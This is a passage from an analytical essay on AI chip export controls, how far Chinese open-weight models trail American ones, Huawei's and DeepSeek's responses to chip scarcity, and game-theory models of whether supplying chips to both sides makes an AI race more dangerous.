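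Other groups used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has separate figures for general ability and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also covers cybersecurity. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks models can finish, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and some with secret ones.

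| Source | Test | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
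| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is widest on private benchmarks, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Three months therefore probably understates the gap in practical work. In *On Kimi K3* (thezvi), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind. His best guess was six, and he thought the model did better on tests than it would in use.

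The gap hasn't grown much either. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert found it surprising that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

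Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, on December 1. Raschka found it about six months behind the leading closed model, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford, so a developer can lag for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as its aims, its staff or how much it chooses to spend on one model.

### How a large gap in chips becomes a small gap in time

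A sixteenfold shortage of compute sounds as though it should put a country many years behind. It doesn't, because developers everywhere use much more compute each year. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

**Delay in years = log(leader's advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth).**

Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold compute advantage equals a delay of log 16 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 21 months.

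Published methods shorten the delay. Suppose researchers find ways to get the same result with 2.6 times less compute each year, and Chinese developers learn these methods as soon as American ones do. Useful compute then grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, and the delay falls to log 16 ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.1 years, or 13 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress also arrived at about 13 months for a sixteenfold advantage. The Institute estimates that the actual gap is 6.5 months and attributes most of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

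Distillation certainly goes on, but how much it helps is disputed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in people believing that they copied it. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own design changes. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, as saying that K3's results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone.

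A smaller American advantage would also leave less for distillation to explain. At the seven-to-one ratio in Epoch AI's count, the expected delay is only about nine months. Rented chips are one reason the true ratio might be closer to seven than sixteen. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credited K3 to a talented small team, but also pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

A developer with few chips can also put most of them into one model. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, by using satellite photographs of its cooling equipment to calculate how much power the site could use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the estimate as about 81,000 H100 equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. At peak speed, Horinger could complete a training run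 the size of Grok 4's in about 72 days, compared with five for Colossus 2. The Chinese site could still produce such a model, but in the same time the American site could train fourteen, or train one and run many experiments.

Comparing released models may also understate the gap between American and Chinese developers. American companies sometimes hold back a finished model for months while they test it or use it for their own research. If an American developer waits three months before releasing a model and a Chinese one waits a week, a three-month gap between the releases means the Chinese model was finished nearly six months after the American one.

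How much harm refusal prevents therefore depends on the kind of harm. A shortage of chips delays a model that could help design a biological weapon by only a few months. There is more reason to refuse if the fear is that a government will use AI to read everyone's messages, since that takes compute every day, though the shortage also limits harmless services. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made a similar distinction about K3. He thought China had nearly caught up in what its models could do, but that Moonshot would probably have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve millions of users.

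### Why it is hard to credit the controls

None of this evidence isolates the effect of American controls. To do that, a researcher would need to know how Chinese developers would have done since 2022 with free access to Nvidia's chips. Comparing the years before and after the first controls doesn't help much, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after them and changed how much everyone spent on AI.

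Spending could explain a large part of the gap in compute. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the five largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, against $102 billion for China's four main technology companies. That is 7.5 to one, almost the same as the ratio of compute in Epoch AI's count. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, so the controls may have held down their spending as well.

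A small measured effect would also be hard to interpret. Chinese developers have had smuggled and rented chips throughout, so the record since 2022 shows the effect of leaky controls. If Chinese models trail by only four months, the reason could be that compute matters less than people thought, which would make a supplier's refusal pointless, or that the controls never cut off enough compute, which would be a reason for every supplier to refuse.

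### What the remote-access rule could show

The November rule is a better test than most because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Moonshot depends on overseas chips, while a developer that trains mainly in its own data centers in China should see little effect at first. If Moonshot falls behind such a developer over the next year, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause. If both slow down together, the better explanation is something that affects them equally, such as American companies' efforts to block distillation.

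Kimi K4's release date will be informative. Moonshot's usual schedule would bring the model out in January 2027, but the insider quoted by The Business Times expected it around the middle of that year. By Raschka's method, a model that is two months behind on release is eight months behind after half a year without a successor, and 14 months behind after a full year. Moonshot could limit the lag with smaller updates, as it did when it released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3.

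Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. One person familiar with the work blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The model was already behind schedule when the rule began, so the rule can't have caused the whole delay.

Server rents should respond to restrictions sooner than release dates do. If many Chinese developers lose access to chips abroad, they will bid for those still available in China, and the monthly rent for an H100 server in eastern China should rise well above September's 87,000 yuan. Rents in Malaysia should fall as operators look for other tenants. But Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbors, which could keep Malaysian rents high by limiting supply.

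Early results could mislead in either direction. Existing operators have until mid-February to get licenses, and Moonshot may have done much of K4's training before the rule took effect. Releasing K4 on time would therefore be weak evidence that the rule has failed, and the model after K4 will be a better test.

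## Do restrictions change what rivals build, from chips to models?

A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips will spend its money on whatever else it can get, usually a Chinese chip. Jensen Huang argues that refusing to sell therefore builds up the competitor Americans fear. If he is right, a supplier that refuses in order to help its country may be hurting it. A shortage of chips could also change the models, by pushing developers to make them cheaper to run or to give them away.

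### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 that year. Huawei expects its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

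The chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory:

| Chip | Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8.0 |

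Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100 and less than a sixth as much as a B300. Counting both the number of chips and their speed, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute. Huawei is more competitive on price where memory speed matters most. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300.

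Memory now limits production. In the last months of 2024, before American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascends use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

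Chipmaking machines are the other limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns through repeated exposures on older ones. It fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to no longer limit Ascend production, which is consistent with memory being the tighter limit today.

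Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But distant chips in such a system share connections that can get congested, and Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders need to judge how well the system works.

Whether refusal strengthens Huawei depends on which supplier refuses. Huawei gains customers when Nvidia turns developers away, but it can't make enough chips for all of them because ASML and the Korean memory makers turn Chinese chip companies away. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia. It can charge more because developers want more chips than it can make, even though it is making nearly twice as many as in 2025. The extra profit could pay for factories later, so Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026.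 But even under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

### Who has taken Nvidia's place in China

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to data from the research firm IDC cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip unit 4% and Hygon 3%.

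Nvidia's sales fell 44% to 678,000 chips, a loss of about 530,000. Huawei gained about half that number, rising from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. The market still grew by about 5%, so Huawei and other suppliers together must have replaced all the units Nvidia lost.

They may have replaced the lost arithmetic too. IDC doesn't identify the Nvidia chips in its figures, but the main one that Nvidia could legally sell in China in early 2025 was the H20, which does less than a third of the arithmetic of an Ascend 950. That made it much easier for Chinese companies to replace than an H100 would have been. Washington limited the H20's performance to restrict what Chinese developers could do, but this also reduced the competition Huawei faced from Nvidia.

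Company executives describe a more complete change. Huang has said Nvidia's share fell from 95% to zero. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu spoke three months after IDC's figures end, so he may be right about recent sales. But Huang wants looser American controls and Xu wants customers, while IDC sells to both sides of the market.

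### Why developers still train on Nvidia's chips

Developers write most of a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. Engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Huawei released its own system, CANN, in 2018. A familiar type of model may need few changes to run on CANN, but a new design needs new kernels, and a badly written kernel can leave an expensive chip idle much of the time.

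Moving a finished model to a different kind of chip is easier than moving training. A company can serve users from many small groups of chips and switch one group at a time. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, and a software fault can stop all of them. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

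Inference has moved much further. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model before releasing it in April 2026, so that engineers could tune it for Ascend, but didn't offer Nvidia or AMD the same. V4 ran on Huawei's systems on the day of release. Nvidia's own inference software handled it poorly, and SemiAnalysis had to fix some of the code, so for this model at least, CUDA briefly had no advantage.

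Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so DeepSeek alone would need at least half a year's output.

CUDA became good because large, demanding customers like this found its faults and Nvidia fixed them. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for CANN, since scarce chips give them a reason to tune their code closely and many already share their methods. This is the best evidence for Huang's warning about software. But Epoch AI also judges that CANN is still years behind, and that Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

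### Beijing's part in the shift

The H200 offers a rough test of who is responsible for Chinese buyers turning to Huawei. Washington stopped blocking the chip in December 2025, and Chinese companies soon ordered more than 2 million, against Nvidia's stock of about 700,000, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. If American restrictions had been the only cause, large numbers of H200s should then have reached China.

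Beijing kept out most of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States allowed Chinese companies to buy. Officials worried that foreign chips would slow the growth of China's own industry. The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025) reports that they also considered requiring each buyer to purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips. China's planning agency now approves each order separately. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by the fall of 2026, although the United States allowed each company up to 100,000.

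Regulators have encouraged companies to use the rest in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 are waiting, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. But the city can't power them. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the stockpile would need

600,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 750 megawatts,

and all of Hong Kong's existing data centers together have about 581.

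Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors for inference, CNA reports, citing The Information. Beijing is letting in some foreign chips for training, which Huawei's chips can't yet do well, while reserving for Huawei the inference work its chips can handle.

The H200 offer is an imperfect test because it came after American restrictions. China's government had wanted a strong chip industry for years, and set up a national fund for one in 2014, yet it let Nvidia supply nearly the whole market for AI chips. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and restricted AI chips in 2022, relying on American suppliers looked much riskier. The H200 offer did little to change that, because it covered an older chip under a license that a future president or Congress could cancel, and Nvidia stopped shipping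 in November anyway.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives three reasons why Chinese buyers of older types of chips are choosing domestic ones: they want protection against future controls, the government pushes them to, and the Chinese products have improved. All three probably apply to AI chips too, though nobody has measured how much each one matters. America's refusal to sell seems to have started the move away from Nvidia, and Beijing now has its own reasons to continue it. A supplier that resumes sales can't reverse the shift unless Beijing agrees.

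Chinese companies would still buy a lot of American hardware if both governments let them. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that needs no license, for over $35 billion. That is nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year, though the orders may not all be filled.

### What economists found about earlier controls

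Economists had studied similar restrictions before AI chips became the main issue. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matched 732 Chinese organizations from American export-control lists with a database of business relationships. It compared American companies that had a customer on the lists with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

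The American suppliers dropped the listed customers, as Washington intended. They also dropped many unlisted Chinese customers and took on fewer new ones, probably because they feared that their goods would reach a listed company or that Washington would list more companies. They didn't find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Their shares fell by 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a loss of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. Capital spending didn't fall significantly, which is some evidence against the idea that losing Chinese sales quickly forces American companies to cut investment, though the study didn't measure research spending.

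The listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. That only partly supports Huang, because a company that replaces an American chip supplier with a Chinese one has the same number of suppliers even if its new chips are half as fast. The relationship data also end in 2023, too early to show much about the AI chip controls.

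Later studies reach different conclusions about whether restrictions make Chinese companies more innovative. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. Officials had planned to restrict 77 types of product but spared 18 after a review, so the paper could compare Chinese importers of restricted goods with importers of the spared ones. Importers of restricted goods raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Among Chinese companies that supplied them with restricted goods, related patent applications more than quadrupled. But the importers bought 55% less of the restricted goods from all foreign countries combined, so other foreign suppliers hadn't filled the gap.

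*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending among companies on the Entity List. One possible reason is that the list does more damage than the 2007 rule did, leaving companies with less to spend on research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that a listing cuts a Chinese company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, but generally does not put it out of business.

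The refused company's new suppliers are more likely to gain. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that after a listing, the shares of the listed company's American suppliers fell by 2.9% and those of its Chinese suppliers rose by 3.5%. Huawei gains by supplying developers whom Nvidia can't serve, but it also loses because TSMC and the foreign memory makers have to refuse its business.

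### How DeepSeek's models use less memory

The effect on models is easiest to see at DeepSeek, which publishes its designs in detail. Much of its work reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it uses numbers called keys and values that it has already computed for every earlier token. It stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows as the text gets longer.

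*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares its cache with that of a common design, which stores eight sets of keys and eight of values in each layer of the model. Each set has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. For one token in one layer, that comes to

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes.

With the common design, a model with 60 layers would need about 246 kilobytes of cache per token, or 246 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens, which is more than three H100s can hold. DeepSeek's V4 models need about 2% as much, or roughly 5 gigabytes. A smaller cache also saves time, because chips running the common design have to read the whole cache to produce each new token. At an H100's memory speed, reading 246 gigabytes takes 73 milliseconds, while reading 5 gigabytes takes 1.5 milliseconds.

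DeepSeek made its models' key-value cache more efficient in stages. Its V2 model of 2024 stored a short summary from which it could reconstruct the keys and values, according to *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report* (2026). V4 also merges the entries of neighboring tokens, and in some layers it reads only the most relevant entries. It stores most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which alone nearly halves the size of the cache.

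The designs also reduce computation. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. Engineers call this a mixture of experts because the model sends each token to a few of its many specialized parts. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and needs 10% as much cache, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. The savings are smaller for short texts, and the chips must still store all 1.6 trillion parameters.

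### Whether scarcity made the models efficient

These methods save fast memory, the resource that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get. Export controls may have prompted them, but developers everywhere have reason to save memory, because they all pay for it and cheaper models attract customers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a later model with further compression, presents the savings as a way to make long-running AI agents affordable to more people, the same reason an American company would give.

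Companies with plenty of chips have also worked on the problem. Google researchers developed the common memory-saving cache design that DeepSeek uses as its baseline. The French developer Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in 2023, when it could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford. Epoch AI notes that memory is expensive outside China too, and that Nvidia is considering putting less of it in a future flagship chip.

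Better evidence comes from details that only a restricted developer would need. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China with slower connections to other chips, to stay within the 2022 limits. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips. A developer with H100s would have had less reason to do this. The controls therefore probably shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering, though it might well have built the smaller cache anyway.

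This efficiency doesn't cancel the effect of a refusal, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American developers, who have many more chips, can use them too. But the efficiency does reduce the harm a refusal causes to a rival's ordinary users, since the same chips can serve more of them.

### Why a developer short of chips might give its model away

Chinese developers release the parameters, or weights, of most of their best models, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to. A developer that keeps its model closed has to run it for every customer. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Moonshot had to stop taking subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3, but anyone with enough hardware could still download the model and run it.

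Outsiders also do some of the engineering. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release, and AMD's engineers greatly improved its speed on AMD chips over the following month, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek didn't have to supply the chips for either effort.

But companies with plenty of compute release weights too. Meta began doing so in 2023 while it was buying enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo. Chinese companies also have other motives. Many foreign customers don't want to send their data to a server in China, and open weights let them run the model at home. Alibaba can earn money by renting out chips to people who run its free models. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that he saw open release more as a matter of culture than of business, and that it helped him attract talent.

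If chip scarcity were the main reason Chinese developers release their models openly, those with more chips should keep more of their models closed. Alibaba has far more compute than Moonshot, and it kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. That fits the theory, but a large company may also close its best model because it can charge more for it. Scarcity probably makes open release more attractive to small Chinese developers but isn't the reason most of them started doing it.

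Open release also limits what a supplier can achieve by refusing to serve a developer. Amazon's cloud has offered DeepSeek's models to customers since 2025. An American company can turn away a Chinese developer, but its chips can still run that developer's model for other customers.

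## Does supplying both sides make the race more dangerous?

A supplier that sells chips to both American and Chinese developers may change how carefully those developers use them. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to rush its safety tests, and chips can bring a distant rival closer. Defenders of trade answer that countries lose more from a conflict when they depend on each other's products. Nobody has seen how a race to build very powerful AI ends, so most of the evidence comes from game theory, which models how rational rivals would act under stated assumptions.

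### A race that rewards carelessness

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has three properties:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good the team is at building AI.
- **Safety (*s*)** is how careful it chooses to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much it minds losing, from 0 for not at all to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

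Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

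*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ ÷ *e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ ÷ *e*. If the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

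Suppose the leader's capability is 1, the follower's is 0.2, and enmity is 1. If a supplier sells the follower enough chips to raise its capability to 0.8, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, even though neither team has become more reckless by nature. The risk would stay at 20% only if the sale also cut enmity to 0.25.

If the supplier had raised both teams' capabilities by 0.6, the gap and the risk would have stayed the same. A supplier can therefore serve both sides without making this race more dangerous, but whether it does so depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose American developers have 7 million chips and Chinese developers have 1 million. A supplier then sells 600,000 more to the Americans and 300,000 more to the Chinese, which is the most the H200 rule's 50% cap would allow. The American lead grows from 6 million chips to 6.3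 million, but the ratio falls from 7:1 to about 5.8:1. The ratio is probably the better guide, because each additional chip adds less to a developer's results than the one before.

### What the model assumes

In this model, the first team to build powerful AI wins and the race ends, each team decides only once how careful to be, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model's units of capability don't correspond to months or chips, so nobody can use it to convert China's lag of a few months behind American AI into a probability of disaster.

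The relevant gap is also the one between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. Several American developers compete closely with one another. If the two leading teams are both American, refusing chips to a Chinese developer in third place doesn't widen that gap. The refusal could still matter if an American developer minds losing to a Chinese rival much more than losing to another American one, but in the model, enmity is the same between every pair of teams.

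Knowing more about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know them all. A supplier's published sales figures could therefore do harm by revealing that a race is close. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes both this effect and an opposing one, in which states that discover they are far apart compete less.

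In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and continually adjust their speed. Mutual restraint can then last, because each company knows that if it cheats, the other will resume racing. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is of profit-making companies, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

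How suddenly powerful AI arrives partly determines whether it is more realistic to model the race as a single choice or a continuing contest. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic treated the competition with China as make-or-break and urged democracies to defend their lead in compute, according to The Decoder. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that everything will be decided within two years, and points out that Dario Amodei's earlier essay had set the date at 2026 or 2027. If the deadline keeps moving, rivals have more time to respond to each other, and the single-choice model becomes less realistic.

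### When more chips can make developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled the supply of compute directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

**odds = *k* × (safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)**,

where *k* is a constant, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

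Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a supplier doubles a developer's compute without changing how the developer divides it. The odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If the odds were 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) and θ is 2, they fall to about 2.8 to 1 (74%). If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1 (83%). Supplying both sides with more compute is therefore safer when compute helps safety research keep up with capability. Researchers know much less about how compute improves safety than about how it improves performance.

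In the model, the race is also safer when one developer has so large an advantage that its rivals can barely compete, because that developer can win easily while spending heavily on safety. But a modest advantage can reduce safety. A supplier that slightly favors its home developers might therefore do more harm than one that treats all developers alike or favors its own enormously.

A state that is behind in the race may be more dangerous than one that is level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a state some way behind a bitter enemy, but still with a chance, will gamble on risky technology to get ahead, and that catching up lowers the risk to both. It also argues that a follower will wait if it is very weak or the rivals are less hostile, and that catching up then makes it more likely to use the risky technology. Supplying chips to a strong Chinese developer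 that is behind could therefore reduce the danger in a very hostile race but increase it in a milder one.

A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but carried a growing chance of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, though whether the opponent had just chosen it was a more reliable predictor. The researchers found these patterns after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, so the results are weak evidence about a disaster that harms everyone.

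### Whether equals find it easier to agree

The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It signed the first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly comparable. Supplying a rival developer might likewise give its government more confidence to negotiate. But the two sides built thousands of warheads in those 26 years, and a similar delay with AI could be disastrous.

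*The IAEA Solution* by Stafford and Trager (2022) examines a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, because a leader that is far ahead has no need to share and a follower that is nearly level has little reason to give up the technology. Chips could be part of what the leader offers. A government might, for example, let suppliers sell a rival plenty of chips for inference if the rival's developers gave up the largest training runs.

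An agreement to pause development is harder to police when the two sides are nearly equal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines that two countries have paused and one secretly resumes. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and relies heavily on the leader's published or leaked ideas, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Inspectors then have less time to find the secret project, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

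Adding compute during a pause also makes cheating quicker. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months if compute doubles every six months, but for only 11 months if it doubles every three. A supplier that kept filling both sides' data centers would therefore shorten the agreement, even if it treated them identically.

Gan's figures come from a scenario he chose to illustrate the argument, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size. Restricting hardware helps only modestly. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. A supplier worried about the race might do as much good by protecting its customers' models from theft as by refusing to sell chips.

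*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level. If the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the follower keeps going. But if both governments fear losing control of AI enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about fear, because a disaster that would hit both sides does not affect either side's choice between moving first and waiting. Governments' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than suppliers' sales to them.

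### Dependence as protection and as a weapon

When rival countries trade chips, both the buyer and the seller have something to lose from a war. This is the traditional argument that trade promotes peace, and it gives suppliers a reason to serve both sides even if neither becomes friendlier.

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why such ties can also threaten a country. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch other countries or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, largely shutting them out of international payments.

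The supply of AI chips works the same way. Location checks and customer screening let American companies and officials see where compute goes, and export licenses let officials block it. A Chinese developer that trains on Nvidia's chips gives the United States both kinds of power. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) notes that countries respond by developing alternatives. China's support for Huawei is one example.

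Dependence can even make war more likely if a country expects to lose its supplies. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. After the United States froze Japanese assets in July and the oil stopped, Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before Japan's own reserves ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. Chips are less vital than oil was, since existing ones keep working after an embargo, but the case suggests that trade discourages a rival from going to war only while the rival expects the trade to continue. American chip policy has changed several times since 2022, so China has little reason to expect that.

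### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that major powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate them or escape control. They expect this threat to discourage anyone from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

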